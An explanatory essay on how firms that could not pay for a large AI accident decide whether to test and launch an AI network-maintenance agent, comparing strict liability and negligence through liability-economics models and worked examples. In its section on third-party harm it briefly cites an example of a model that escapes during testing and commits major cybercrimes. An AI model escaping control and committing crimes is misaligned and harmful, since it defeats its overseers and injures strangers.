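# How the ability to survive failure shapes the risks AI deployers take

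## Deployers, losses and the right amount of risk

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write software, answer customers' questions, screen applications and run equipment. When such a system causes an accident, the victims can often sue the organisation that used it under tort law, which governs when victims can recover their losses from whoever caused them. These lawsuits compensate victims, but economists stress that they also give organisations a reason to prevent accidents they would otherwise have to pay for. That reason depends on the organisation having enough money to pay. A large bank could pay for almost any accident its software might cause, while a company with twenty employees and one product might go bankrupt and leave the victims with only part of what the court awarded.

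Do organisations that cannot absorb a large loss take more risk with AI than they should, or less? Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to launch the same AI agent, a program that would maintain paying clients' computer networks on its own, installing updates and changing settings. Both firms have the same version and know the same facts about it. A faulty update could spread beyond the clients and shut down the networks of other businesses, which would lose $50m between them. The first firm could pay the $50m and carry on. The second has far less than that, so it could not pay in full the damages a court could award. Such a firm is called judgment-proof, although a court can still take everything it has. If the two firms differ in how thoroughly they test the agent, or in whether they launch it, the reason must be what a $50m accident would do to each of them.

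### Who runs the system and who gets hurt

Both firms are deployers, meaning organisations that put an AI system to use in a product, service or internal process, whether or not they built it. A developer builds and trains an AI model, and may deploy it too. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act instead defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system "under its authority" other than for personal purposes, and a "provider" as, among others, a company that has a system built and sells it under its own name. A startup selling an agent that runs on another company's model could therefore be a provider in EU law and still a deployer in the broader sense used here.

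Developers and deployers are often aware of different risks. According to *Framing Risk* (2023), by the US standards agency NIST, developers often do not know how others will use their systems, and deployers may not realise that their own use carries risks the developer did not anticipate. NIST's *Appendix A* adds that an outside supplier may tolerate more or less risk than the deployer does.

If the second firm's money runs out, its owners do not have to make up the difference. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose what they invested but need not pay its debts from their own wealth. The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, describe this as the prevailing rule for corporate torts in the United States and elsewhere for more than a century. Hou (2023), a finance researcher at Cambridge, gives the example of Manville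 Corporation, which for decades hid the health effects of the asbestos in its products. By 1982 it faced more than 16,500 lawsuits and filed for bankruptcy. The company set up a fund of over $2 billion for claimants, but no shareholder had to pay personally. The rule makes no difference to victims as long as the company can pay, so it would affect the second firm's victims but not the first's.

A firm's incentive to take care also depends on whether the victims are its customers. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, the economist Steven Shavell (2002) gives the example of a product that costs 10 to make and causes expected accident losses of 9 per unit. A precaution costing 2 would cut those losses to 3. Suppose customers bear their own losses and know the risks. The careless maker's product then costs them 19 in total (a price of 10 plus losses of 9), while the careful maker's costs them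 15 (a price of 12 plus losses of 3). The careless maker therefore loses its customers even if nobody sues.

Third-party harm is harm to people who have no contract with the firm, so they cannot withhold a purchase or charge the firm for the risk. AI harms both customers and third parties. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) gives the example of a customer whose AI coding agent introduces a bug and brings down a core platform. His third-party cases range from a model that reproduces someone else's copyrighted text to one that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. (Trout works at a company that underwrites AI risk, which is relevant when he recommends insurance.) The AI Act's drafters also recognised third-party harm, remarking in *Recital 13* (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) that using a system may affect people other than the deployer.

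The difference between customers and strangers is smaller in practice, because Shavell's argument depends on customers being able to judge the risk. He doubts that ordinary buyers can judge it for complicated products, and thinks commercial buyers do better. A client that cannot tell a well-tested agent from an untested one puts little more pressure on the deployer than a stranger does. Strangers bear all of the $50m in the example, so any pressure on the firms has to come from somewhere other than their customers.

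### An efficient amount of risk

Economists use efficiency as the benchmark for whether a firm takes "too much" risk. A choice is efficient if it minimises the sum of expected harm and the cost of preventing it, and if the firm goes ahead only when the benefit exceeds that sum. Zero risk is a poor benchmark because a firm can guarantee that its agent never causes an accident only by never switching it on. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive.

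Suppose the agent has a 4% chance of causing the $50m accident if the firm launches it untested, and tests costing $0.9m would reduce that chance to 1%. Expected harm is the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

| | Cost of tests | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Expected social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | $0 | 4% | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Tested | $0.9m | 1% | $0.5m | $1.4m |

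The tests remove $1.5m of expected harm for $0.9m, so the firm should run them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) uses *x* for spending on care, *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident at that level of care and *h* for the harm. The efficient firm picks the *x* that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The American judge Learned Hand made a similar comparison in a 1947 opinion, calling a party negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent.

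The firm must also decide whether to launch the agent at all. It should do so only if the benefit, after ordinary running costs, exceeds $1.4m. That benefit includes the agent's value to the firm's clients as well as its owners. The firm should launch an agent worth $3m but not one worth $1m, even though the tests would make it much safer. An agent worth $1.7m is worth launching only if the firm runs the tests.

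*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares legal rules using these two decisions, which economists call care and activity level. Care is spending or effort that makes an activity safer. Activity level is how much of the risky activity a firm does, if any. A driver takes care by slowing down for bends and reduces the activity level by leaving the car at home. For a deployer, testing before launch is care, and the number of networks it hands over to the agent is its activity level.

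A firm can therefore take too much risk by launching the agent untested or by launching an agent worth less than $1.4m. It can take too little by shelving an agent worth more than $1.4m or by adding precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. After the tests, $0.5m of expected harm remains, so even a safeguard that removed all the remaining danger would be worth only $0.5m. A firm that spends $3m perfecting an agent worth $1m makes both kinds of error, because it spends too much on precautions for an agent it should have shelved.

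The benchmark considers only total cost. Shavell sets aside who bears the loss, on the ground that taxes and transfers can redistribute income, and mostly leaves out the idea that a wrongdoer owes the victim compensation as a matter of justice. Readers who care about either will want more from liability law. The benchmark is also hard to apply to AI, because the 4% and the 1% are assumptions and NIST reports that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk. With $50m at stake, tests costing $0.9m are worth their price only if they lower the chance of an accident by more than 1.8 percentage points. A firm that honestly believed its untested agent had a 1% chance of causing the accident would therefore be right, on its own estimate, to skip them.

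### What liability does to a firm that can pay

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for harm it causes however careful it was. The first firm, with $50m, therefore faces the expected costs in the table, $2.0m without tests and $1.4m with them, so it tests. If its revenue reflects what the agent is worth to clients, it also launches only when the benefit exceeds $1.4m.

Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose courts require the tests. A firm that skips them faces the full $2.0m in expected damages, while a firm that runs them spends $0.9m and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. So the firm still runs the tests. But it launches any agent worth more than $0.9m, because the remaining $0.5m of expected harm falls on the victims. It would launch an agent worth $1.1m even though the social cost is $1.4m. Even a firm with unlimited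 money can take too much risk under this rule, so a fair comparison between the two firms has to use the same rule for both.

Another gap in negligence is that courts can enforce only the precautions they can observe and assess. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For a deployer, the equivalent might be how closely its staff read the agent's logs. A strictly liable firm has reason to get even these precautions right, since it pays for every accident they would have prevented.

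Negligence is nevertheless the dominant rule. Shavell notes that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, and generally also require the activity to be uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) criticises the uncommonness requirement. Software that maintains office networks is unlikely to meet either condition.

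Europe is moving partway towards strict liability. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement a new Product Liability Directive. It covers AI and other software and makes manufacturers and some other parties liable regardless of fault, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Claimants must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, as Cooley's *European Tech Regulation* explains. Outside the directive, victims must rely on general tort and contract law, according to The Corporate Times' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* (2026). A deployer that only uses someone else's system will therefore probably face fault-based claims in most cases.

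In the United States, Colorado passed a law requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law, effective from January 2027, keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping but drops the duty of reasonable care.

### Attitudes and incentives

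All these calculations assume the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1% chance of losing $50m as equivalent to a certain loss of $0.5m. A risk-averse owner would pay more than $0.5m to avoid that risk, and might shelve an agent worth $2m because of it. The firm would then be taking less risk than is efficient, even if it could pay for the full loss.

Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral. Hansmann and Kraakman find this assumption reasonable for a subsidiary of a large corporation, which may have many unrelated projects and whose shareholders can spread their money across other companies. They find it less realistic for an individual who is a company's sole owner.

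A firm's attitude to risk differs from the incentives it faces. Two equally risk-neutral firms can make opposite choices about the same agent because an accident would cost them different amounts. NIST's term "risk tolerance" combines attitude and incentives. It means an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, which NIST allows to vary with legal requirements and resources as well as priorities. Founders who launch an agent without testing it may be reckless, or they may be cautious but face tests that would cost more than they save.

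The second firm has one reason to test less than the first and one reason to test more. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a firm counts a judgment larger than its assets as a loss of only those assets, so the tests save the second firm less in court than they save the first. But the same accident would probably put the second firm out of business. Its owners would then lose continuation value, which is what staying in business is worth to them beyond the assets that victims or creditors could seize. The wish to keep that value gives them a survival motive for testing that the first firm lacks. Trout therefore lists inability to pay and the survival motive as separate distortions. Their relative strength will vary from firm to firm, because a startup with little money may have a very profitable future to protect or hardly any future.

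## When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

If a firm has only $5m, its owners have the same financial reason to avoid an accident costing $50m as one costing $5m. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100m in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

Shavell's 1986 paper used this observation to model how much care such injurers take, which activities they engage in and whether they insure. Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, had already compared strict liability with negligence for injurers who might be unable to pay, but in a setting without insurance. In Shavell's model, injurers can lose only their assets, so continuation value is left out.

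### Testing and launching with $5m

Let *H* be the harm and *A* the firm's assets; *x* is again spending on care and *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident. A strictly liable firm with enough money to pay for the harm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. If *A* is less than *H*, the firm pays only *A* after an accident, so a risk-neutral firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*. Care costs the same as before, but reducing the chance of an accident saves the owners less.

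The owners have $5m at stake, so they expect to lose $0.2m (4% of $5m) if they launch the agent untested and $0.05m (1%) if they test it first. The tests would reduce their expected loss by $0.15m but cost $0.9m, so the firm skips them. The other $1.35m of the tests' benefit would have gone to the victims.

The firm also launches too readily. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral injurer goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*, but it should do so only when the benefit exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. The $5m firm, which spends nothing on tests, therefore launches any agent worth more than $0.2m, although the efficient minimum is $1.4m. If the agent is worth $0.3m, the owners' expected gain is $0.1m, while the victims' expected uncompensated loss is $1.8m (4% of the $45m shortfall).

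### How much money a firm needs before testing pays

The tests lower the chance of an accident by three percentage points, so under strict liability they save the owners 3% of whatever an accident would cost them. That saving matches the $0.9m cost of the tests when the firm has $30m. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012) gives the general formula for a firm choosing between two levels of care. The minimum assets at which the firm has reason to take more care equal the cost of that care divided by the reduction in the probability of an accident. A firm can therefore have good reason to test even if it could not pay for all the harm. One with $35m would run the tests, although an accident would leave the victims $15m short.

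Under negligence, testing starts to pay once a firm has $22.5m in assets. The tests that courts require cost $0.9m, and running them removes the owners' entire 4% chance of losing those assets ($0.9m / 4% = $22.5m). Under strict liability, a firm that runs the tests still faces a 1% chance of losing everything, so the same spending reduces the risk by only three percentage points.

| Firm's assets | Saving from tests, strict liability | Saving from tests, negligence | Does the firm spend $0.9m on tests? |
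|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $0.15m | $0.20m | Under neither rule |
| $25m | $0.75m | $1.00m | Only under negligence |
| $35m | $1.05m | $1.40m | Under both rules |
| $50m | $1.50m | $2.00m | Under both rules |

These thresholds are well below $50m partly because the firm must buy the whole test or none of it, and the test costs much less than the expected harm it prevents. Shavell lets injurers choose any amount of care, and under strict liability any shortfall in assets then leads them to take too little. Suppose the firm can buy any amount of testing, and the chance of an accident is 4% × *e*^(−2*x*), with *x* in millions of dollars. Each extra dollar then reduces the risk a little less than the one before. The efficient firm stops when another dollar of testing would reduce expected harm by only a dollar, which happens at $0.69m, when the chance of an accident is 1%. A strictly liable firm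 with $25m stops at $0.35m and accepts a 2% chance. A firm with less than $12.5m spends nothing.

Under negligence, care jumps once a firm's assets pass a threshold. If courts require the full $0.69m of care, a firm with slightly less than $18.4m in assets spends about $0.19m and accepts that it will be liable, while a firm with slightly more spends the full amount. Shavell proved that this jump always comes before the firm's assets reach the size of the harm. He concluded that inability to pay reduces care less under negligence than under strict liability.

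This advantage depends on how courts treat accidents that care would not have prevented. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, note that a negligent injurer can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. One in four of the untested agent's accidents (1% out of 4%) would have happened even with tests. If courts could identify those accidents and excuse the firm, a firm that skipped the tests would face only a 3% chance of paying, and the threshold would return to $30m. This defence may be practical for software, because experts could run the skipped tests after the accident to see whether they found the fault. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability can even produce more care than negligence when care costs money.

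Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also distinguish firms that cannot pay from firms that nobody sues. If only half of the accidents led to a successful claim, the tests would save a strictly liable firm only $0.75m, even if it had $50m in assets, so it would skip them. A business whose network fails may not be able to tell whose agent caused the failure. Some wealthy deployers may therefore test too little even though they could pay for the harm.

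### A laboratory test

Angelova and colleagues tested the theory on students at the University of Jena. Participants earned 40 tokens by doing sums. In each of five rounds, they faced a 5% chance of causing an accident that would wipe out another participant's money, and they could pay one token to cut that chance to 1%. The other participant had either 30 tokens, which the injurer could always repay, or 50, which was more than the injurer could repay.

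Under strict liability, participants paid for safety 69% of the time when they could cover the loss and 65% of the time when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, which fits Shavell's claim that losses beyond the injurer's assets add nothing to the incentive. But participants were not in the position of the $5m firm, because they always had at least 35 tokens, and with these probabilities a risk-neutral person should pay for safety with as few as 25. The theory therefore predicted they would pay in both cases.

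Participants paid for safety 52% of the time even when they faced no liability, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Strict liability raised this to 67% and negligence to 71%. Many people evidently take some care to protect a stranger even when it costs them money, and the founders of a small company may do so too. The students earned an average of €8.65 from the whole experiment, so it is harder to know whether managers would spend $0.9m of their investors' money to protect strangers.

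### Why the firm does not insure

The $5m firm has little reason to buy liability insurance, even though a premium based on the full $50m could give it the same incentives as a richer firm. If an insurer charged what it expected to pay out, full cover for the untested agent would cost $2.0m, of which only $0.2m would protect the owners' own money. The remaining $1.8m would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so a risk-neutral owner would refuse to buy it.

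Shavell showed that risk-averse owners also go without insurance if their assets are below a critical level. Suppose the insurer can check that the firm has run the tests and lowers the premium to $0.5m, so that tests and insurance together cost $1.4m. Leaving aside revenue from the agent, an owner with $5m would choose between keeping $3.6m for certain and a 96% chance of keeping all $5m. Only an exceptionally cautious person would choose the $3.6m. An owner with $40m has a much better reason to insure, because four-fifths of the premium would protect the owner's own money.

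Above the critical level, owners in Shavell's model buy full cover and take efficient care, provided the insurer can observe that care and adjust the premium. If the insurer cannot observe it, the critical level rises, and owners buy only partial cover and generally do not take efficient care. Under negligence, nobody in the basic model insures, because a firm that takes the required care owes nothing. Shavell adds that risk-averse injurers might still insure if they were unsure how a court would judge them. Deployers of AI agents probably face considerable uncertainty of this kind, since there is no settled view of how much testing a careful deployer should do.

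### Care that limits the damage

The tests make an accident less likely, but a deployer can also limit the harm an accident does, for example by sending each update to a few networks first or installing a mechanism that halts the agent when several networks fail at once. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) show in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* that inability to pay affects this kind of care differently.

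Suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 4%, but releasing updates in stages would cost $0.4m and reduce the harm from $50m to $20m. Staging would reduce expected harm by $1.2m, so the firm should do it. But unlike the tests, which saved the owners of the $5m firm $0.15m, staging is worth nothing to them, because they lose $5m in an accident either way.

Even a firm that could afford the smaller accident may decline to limit the harm. If the firm has $25m and does no staging, its owners expect to lose $1.0m (4% of $25m). With staging, they spend $0.4m and expect to pay $0.8m in damages, for a total of $1.2m. They do better by leaving the harm at $50m and going bankrupt if it occurs. In Dari Mattiacci and de Geest's model, a firm takes efficient care to limit harm only if its assets are at least the reduced harm plus the cost of care divided by the probability of an accident. Here that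 is $20m plus $10m, or $30m. When the model lets firms adjust their level of care, a poorer firm spends nothing on limiting the harm, though it might still spend something if care instead made accidents less likely.

The same reasoning applies to growth. If the $5m firm doubled the number of networks it maintained, and this doubled the harm from a single faulty update to $100m, its expected liability would still be $0.2m. Liability therefore gives a small deployer no reason to worry about how far one failure could spread.

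Another laboratory experiment supports the prediction. In *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, participants acted as two firms that jointly caused harm and could invest to reduce its size. Insolvency led them to invest too little. The set-up resembles an accident for which a developer and a deployer share responsibility, although their contract might change who pays.

### Can a firm that cannot pay be too careful?

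The model so far assumes that taking care does not reduce the firm's assets. This is reasonable for a driver who watches the road, but not for a company that spends $0.9m on tests. An earlier version of Shavell's paper treated care as a money cost, but he dropped this because he thought the effect was unimportant and the mathematics complicated. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, restored the money cost and found that a firm facing possible bankruptcy might take too much care as well as too little.

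If an accident bankrupts the firm, the owners would have lost the money they spent on tests anyway. A dollar spent on tests therefore costs them a dollar only if there is no accident, so its expected cost to them is 1 − *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident. The victims in effect pay the rest, because money spent on tests is no longer there for them to collect.

Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simplified version of Beard's model. After spending *x*, a strictly liable firm has *A* − *x* left to lose, so it minimises

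*x* + *p*(*x*)(*A* − *x*).

Write −*p*′(*x*) for the rate at which extra care lowers the probability of an accident. The firm keeps spending until the benefit of another dollar equals its expected cost:

−*p*′(*x*)(*A* − *x*) = 1 − *p*(*x*).

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p*(*x*) gives

−*p*′(*x*) × (*A* − *x*)/(1 − *p*(*x*)) = 1.

Efficient care satisfies −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1. The firm's condition is the same but with (*A* − *x*)/(1 − *p*(*x*)) in place of *H*, so the firm behaves as if that were the harm. It takes too much care if this figure exceeds *H*.

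The subsidy makes the untested $5m firm act as if the accident would cost it $5.2m ($5m divided by 0.96) instead of $5m, which is still far below $50m. In the all-or-nothing choice about the $0.9m tests, the subsidy lowers the threshold under strict liability only from $30m to $29.7m.

A firm takes excessive care only if the money it has left after spending on care is more than (1 − *p*)*H* but less than *H*, the amount it would need to pay in full. If the harm is $50m and the chance of an accident is 20%, the firm must have between $40m and $50m left. At 1% the range shrinks to between $49.5m and $50m, and at one in 10,000 it is only $5,000 wide.

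The amount of overspending also shrinks. In the earlier example with adjustable testing, where efficient spending is $0.69m and leaves a 1% chance of an accident, only firms with about $50.2m to $50.7m would spend too much, by at most about $5,000. If accidents were much more common and harder to prevent, with a probability of 40% × *e*^(−0.1*x*), efficient spending would be $6.9m and would leave a 20% chance of an accident. Firms with roughly $47m to $58m would then spend too much, by up to $1.7m. Beard's effect could therefore matter for failures that are both frequent and large enough to bankrupt a firm, but it almost disappears for rare disasters.

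Some of these firms have more than $50m because, as Miceli and Segerson show, firms can take more care than is efficient. As assets grow, care starts too low, rises past the efficient level and then drops back once the firm is rich enough to prefer paying for accidents in full. Just below that level of assets, a firm that could have paid for both efficient care and the accident spends so much on care that it can no longer pay for the accident. This does not happen under negligence, since a firm gains nothing by exceeding the required standard.

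Miceli and Segerson also consider the cost of going to court. If each side would spend $1m on a trial, and the firm's legal bill comes out of its assets first, suing a firm with less than $2m is not worthwhile, so such a firm has no reason to take care. A firm with slightly more can deter lawsuits by spending the excess on precautions. With a 4% chance of an accident, this is cheaper than risking a lawsuit only for firms with less than about $2.1m. The $5m firm would have to spend $3m to avoid an expected loss of $0.2m.

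Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) narrow Beard's result further in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, finding that firms overspend only on care that makes accidents less likely. Victims also subsidise spending that limits the damage, but a bankrupt firm's owners gain nothing from a smaller accident, so the subsidy is never enough to cause overspending. When one precaution does both, firms can overspend only if, at the efficient level of care, another dollar spent would reduce the harm by less than a dollar.

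They also identify another reason a firm may take excessive care, which does not depend on the subsidy. The firm may spend less on limiting the damage from accidents and more on preventing them. The firm with $25m that refuses to stage its updates is an example. With staging, an accident would cause $20m of harm, so lowering its probability by one percentage point would be worth $0.2m. Without staging, the owners stand to lose $25m, so the same reduction is worth $0.25m to them. The firm might therefore test more than an efficient firm would, while leaving the harm far larger than it should be. An inspector who looked only at its testing budget could conclude that it was unusually careful.

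A more basic objection is that Beard's firms manage their money badly. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) argues that the owners would do better to pay themselves a dividend straight away than to leave spare cash in a firm where accident victims could take it. Every dollar spent on tests would then be a dollar the owners could have taken home, whether or not an accident happened later. The subsidy would disappear, and the firm would take too little care, as Shavell predicted.

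Their argument fits a mature company with spare profits better than a startup, which may need all its cash to keep operating. It also does not rule out every form of the subsidy. Van 't Veld and colleagues acknowledge that a firm could take excessive care if it bought safety on credit, on terms that did not depend on how careful it was. Their model does not include debt, so they cannot assess that case.

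Their second objection does not depend on dividends. The subsidy on each dollar of care equals the chance of an accident during the period for which the firm commits its spending. For a deployer with a 1% annual chance of an accident, the subsidy would be about one cent per dollar if it set its safety budget once a year, and about a fiftieth of a cent if it reviewed the budget every week. The subsidy shrinks towards zero as the period does.

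van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, later concluded that the excess-care result needs quite specific assumptions and is probably "quantitatively unimportant" even when they hold. The calculations above point the same way for rare accidents. For the $5m firm the dispute hardly matters, because it would need about ten times as much money before the subsidy could lead it to test too much.

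## What a firm loses beyond its assets when it fails

Shavell's model leaves out continuation value, which is what staying in business is worth to a firm's owners. This could be much larger than the firm's $5m in assets. If the owners expected profits of $4m a year indefinitely and discounted future money at 10% a year, the continuation value would be $40m. An accident that bankrupted the firm would cost them this $40m as well as the $5m in assets.

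Owners can lose a business even if it stays open. Trout points out that creditors may take it over in bankruptcy. Victims do better in that case than if the business closes, because any part of it that creditors can take over and sell is an asset available to pay claims. The owners' incentive is the same, because they lose the business either way.

### How much future profit makes a firm careful

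Under strict liability, a risk-neutral firm that would not survive the accident minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)(*A* + *C*), where *A* is again its assets and *C* is its continuation value. With $5m in assets and $40m in continuation value, its owners have $45m at stake. The tests cost $0.9m and lower the chance of an accident by three percentage points, which reduces the owners' expected loss by $1.35m. The firm therefore runs the tests, which it would not do if it had no continuation value to lose.

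Testing is worth its cost once assets and continuation value together reach $30m, so the $5m firm needs a continuation value of at least $25m. After testing, the owners still face a 1% chance of losing $45m, so they also become more selective and launch only agents worth more than $1.35m. A firm that could pay only a tenth of the damages therefore behaves almost the same as one that could pay in full, for which the efficient minimum was $1.4m.

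This close match is a coincidence, because a firm's future profits are unrelated to the harm it might do to strangers. If the continuation value were $200m instead, the owners would have $205m at stake and would launch only agents worth more than $2.95m ($0.9m for the tests plus 1% of $205m). Whether that would make them too timid depends on what happens to the $200m when the firm fails.

If the clients moved to equally good rivals, the rivals would earn the profits that the owners lost. Society would lose only the $50m of harm, and the efficient minimum would still be $1.4m. The firm would be too cautious, because it would shelve every agent worth between $1.4m and $2.95m. But if the value disappeared, for instance because the only team that could build the product broke up, the accident would cost society $250m. The efficient minimum would rise to $3.4m, and the firm would be slightly too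 bold. Its own minimum of $2.95m would be $0.45m too low, which is 1% of the $45m in damages that it could not pay.

| Continuation value | Does the firm test? | Firm launches agents worth more than | Efficient minimum if rivals take over the value | Efficient minimum if the value is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | No | $0.20m | $1.40m | $1.40m |
| $40m | Yes | $1.35m | $1.40m | $1.80m |
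| $200m | Yes | $2.95m | $1.40m | $3.40m |

Most failures would fall between these extremes. If the firm has $200m of continuation value, its choice is exactly right when failure would destroy 77.5% of that value, and too cautious when failure would destroy less. The share is probably well below 77.5% for a startup whose agent runs on another company's model, because competitors can rent the same model and hire the startup's engineers.

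Testing follows the same pattern. In the earlier example with adjustable testing, the $5m firm with no continuation value spent nothing on testing, while the efficient amount was $0.69m. With $40m of continuation value the firm would spend $0.64m, and with $200m it would spend $1.40m. If rivals would take over the $200m business, the efficient amount is still $0.69m, so the firm would spend about twice as much as it should. If the business would be lost, the efficient amount rises to $1.50m, and the firm would spend slightly too little.

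A negligence rule weakens this motive for excessive caution, because a lawsuit cannot bankrupt a firm that has run the required tests. Such a firm would launch any agent worth more than $0.9m, however valuable its future, unless an accident itself would drive its clients away. The $200m matters more if the firm does not know what a court will require. It may then run more tests than any court is likely to require, because one ruling against it would end the business.

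### When safety spending threatens survival

The calculation above assumes that only an accident can close the firm. But most firms that fail do so because they run out of money. Spending $0.9m on tests would use nearly a fifth of the $5m firm's assets, and could itself cause the firm to fail.

Gilpatric and Butler, in *Debt Matters* (2002), developed an early model of how the threat of failure affects a firm's choices. They write the value of a firm with current profit π as roughly

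*V*(π) = π + *F*(π)Φ,

where Φ is the present value of future profits and *F*(π) is the share of them that the firm keeps after the costs of financial distress. The share is close to one for a healthy firm and close to zero for a ruined one. It starts to fall well before the firm defaults, because suppliers demand cash in advance, recruits become wary and customers go elsewhere. Gilpatric and Butler give the example of travellers who hesitate to book with a struggling airline.

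Because *F* is S-shaped, even a risk-neutral firm can act as if it dislikes risk or seeks it. Suppose a firm with $40m of future profits will close if it cannot pay its debts, and it is offered a bet with an equal chance of winning or losing $2m. If it has $1m more than it needs, it should refuse, since losing the bet would also cost it the $40m. If it is $1m short, it should accept, since winning is the only way to save the $40m. Gilpatric and Butler use this to reconcile economists' usual argument that the threat of failure makes firms cautious with legal scholars' warning that firms gamble just before bankruptcy. Some firms do become less careful as they near bankruptcy. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) found that US firms' releases of water pollutants above their permitted limits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached.

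Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric applied the idea to accidents, with environmental pollution in mind, in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017). In their model, which Trout sets out in detail, a firm can become insolvent from poor profits or from having to pay for an accident. Spending on care makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The firm stops spending when the benefit of another dollar of care no longer justifies the added risk of running out of money.

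A firm may take more than the efficient level of care if accidents are the main threat to its survival. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes less care than is efficient, and less than its inability to pay would predict alone. Evans and Gilpatric found the same pattern whether care made accidents less likely or less severe. They define efficient care as the care a fully solvent firm would take under strict liability. This benchmark fits cases where rivals take over a failed firm's business. If the failure destroyed that business instead, some of the care they count as excessive might be worthwhile.

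Both results appear in the example. The firm with $5m in assets and $40m of continuation value gains $0.45m from the tests after paying for them. It would skip them if paying for them raised its chance of running out of cash by more than about 1.1 percentage points, because the expected loss of future profits would then exceed the gain ($0.45m / $40m = 1.1%). A firm with $35m in assets would run the tests even if it had no future to protect. But suppose it also had $40m of continuation value and held most of its assets in equipment it could not quickly sell. If the tests raised its chance of running out of cash by more than about 3.4 points, the wish to survive would make it less careful, and it would skip them.

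A firm with a more valuable future loses more if it has an accident, but also loses more if it runs out of cash while testing. The tests lower the risk of an accident by three percentage points, so a firm with an enormous continuation value is better off testing only if the tests raise its risk of running out of cash by less than that. A startup with three months of cash left could have excellent prospects and still be right, from its owners' point of view, to launch without testing.

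Trout objects to the model's assumption that care only reduces profits. He finds it reasonable when the victims are strangers but much less so when they are customers, since a safer product may sell better. Tests on the network agent would protect strangers' networks and also catch faults that annoy the firm's own clients. If clients noticed the difference and paid for it, the tests would cost the firm less than $0.9m overall and might even help it stay solvent.

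### All-or-nothing prospects

Evans and Gilpatric also assume that a firm's profits have a single-peaked distribution, with middling results the most likely and more extreme ones steadily rarer. They acknowledge that this may not fit a company launching an important product or entering a new market, whose results may cluster around success and failure. Many AI startups are doing one or the other, so the assumption may not fit them.

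The shape of the distribution of outcomes matters because $0.9m of testing closes a firm only if it would otherwise have survived with less than $0.9m to spare. This is fairly likely for a mature company whose typical result is close to bankruptcy. It may be rare for a startup whose product will either flop or take off, because a flop would bankrupt it with or without the tests and a hit would pay for them many times over. The testing budget then has little effect on whether the startup survives, which makes the argument that poor profits discourage care much weaker. But if a partial flop would leave the startup almost exactly out of cash, the same $0.9m could determine whether it survives. Trout notes that when the distribution has two peaks, care often rises and falls as a firm's assets grow, so richer startups are not necessarily more careful.

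When a firm's prospects are all-or-nothing, its owners' motive to keep it alive also changes over time. A 10% chance of a business worth $400m and a 90% chance of nothing give a continuation value of $40m, which is enough to make the owners test before they know how the product will do. They become much more cautious if it succeeds, because they then have $400m to protect, but if it flops they have only the remaining cash to lose.

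### Founders and managers with everything in one firm

These calculations assume that owners are risk-neutral, which is least realistic for founders with almost all their wealth in one company. Suppose a founder has $1m in savings and owns all of the firm with $5m in assets and $40m of continuation value. Suppose also that doubling her wealth is worth the same to her whatever she starts with, which economists call logarithmic utility. An accident would reduce her wealth from $46m to $1m. A risk-neutral owner would launch a tested agent worth more than $1.35m, but this founder would require about $2.7m. She is too cautious if rivals would take over the business, and also if the $40m would be destroyed, because the efficient minimum in that case is only $1.8m.

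Not every founder is this cautious, because people choose whether to start companies. In the model from *Entrepreneurs Legal Institutions and Firm Dynamics*, people who are more willing to bear risk run larger firms, while more risk-averse people may run no firm at all, or a small one with a less valuable future. The most cautious owners may therefore be rare among startups that deploy AI widely enough to cause a $50m accident. Venture capital funds also have much less reason than a founder to fear one company's failure, because they spread their money over many companies.

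Hired managers can be cautious even when they own few shares. Gilpatric and Butler discuss an argument by the economists Greenwald and Stiglitz that outsiders often cannot tell whether bad luck or bad management caused a firm's troubles. Managers therefore expect a failure to damage their reputations whatever its cause, so they hold too much cash and produce too little. In a related model by Milne and Robertson, a firm that must close if its cash falls below a set level becomes more cautious as its cash nears that level. In both models, firms shelve some worthwhile projects. Neither model includes harm to strangers, and a manager who hoards cash to avoid bankruptcy might put strangers at greater risk by cutting the testing budget.

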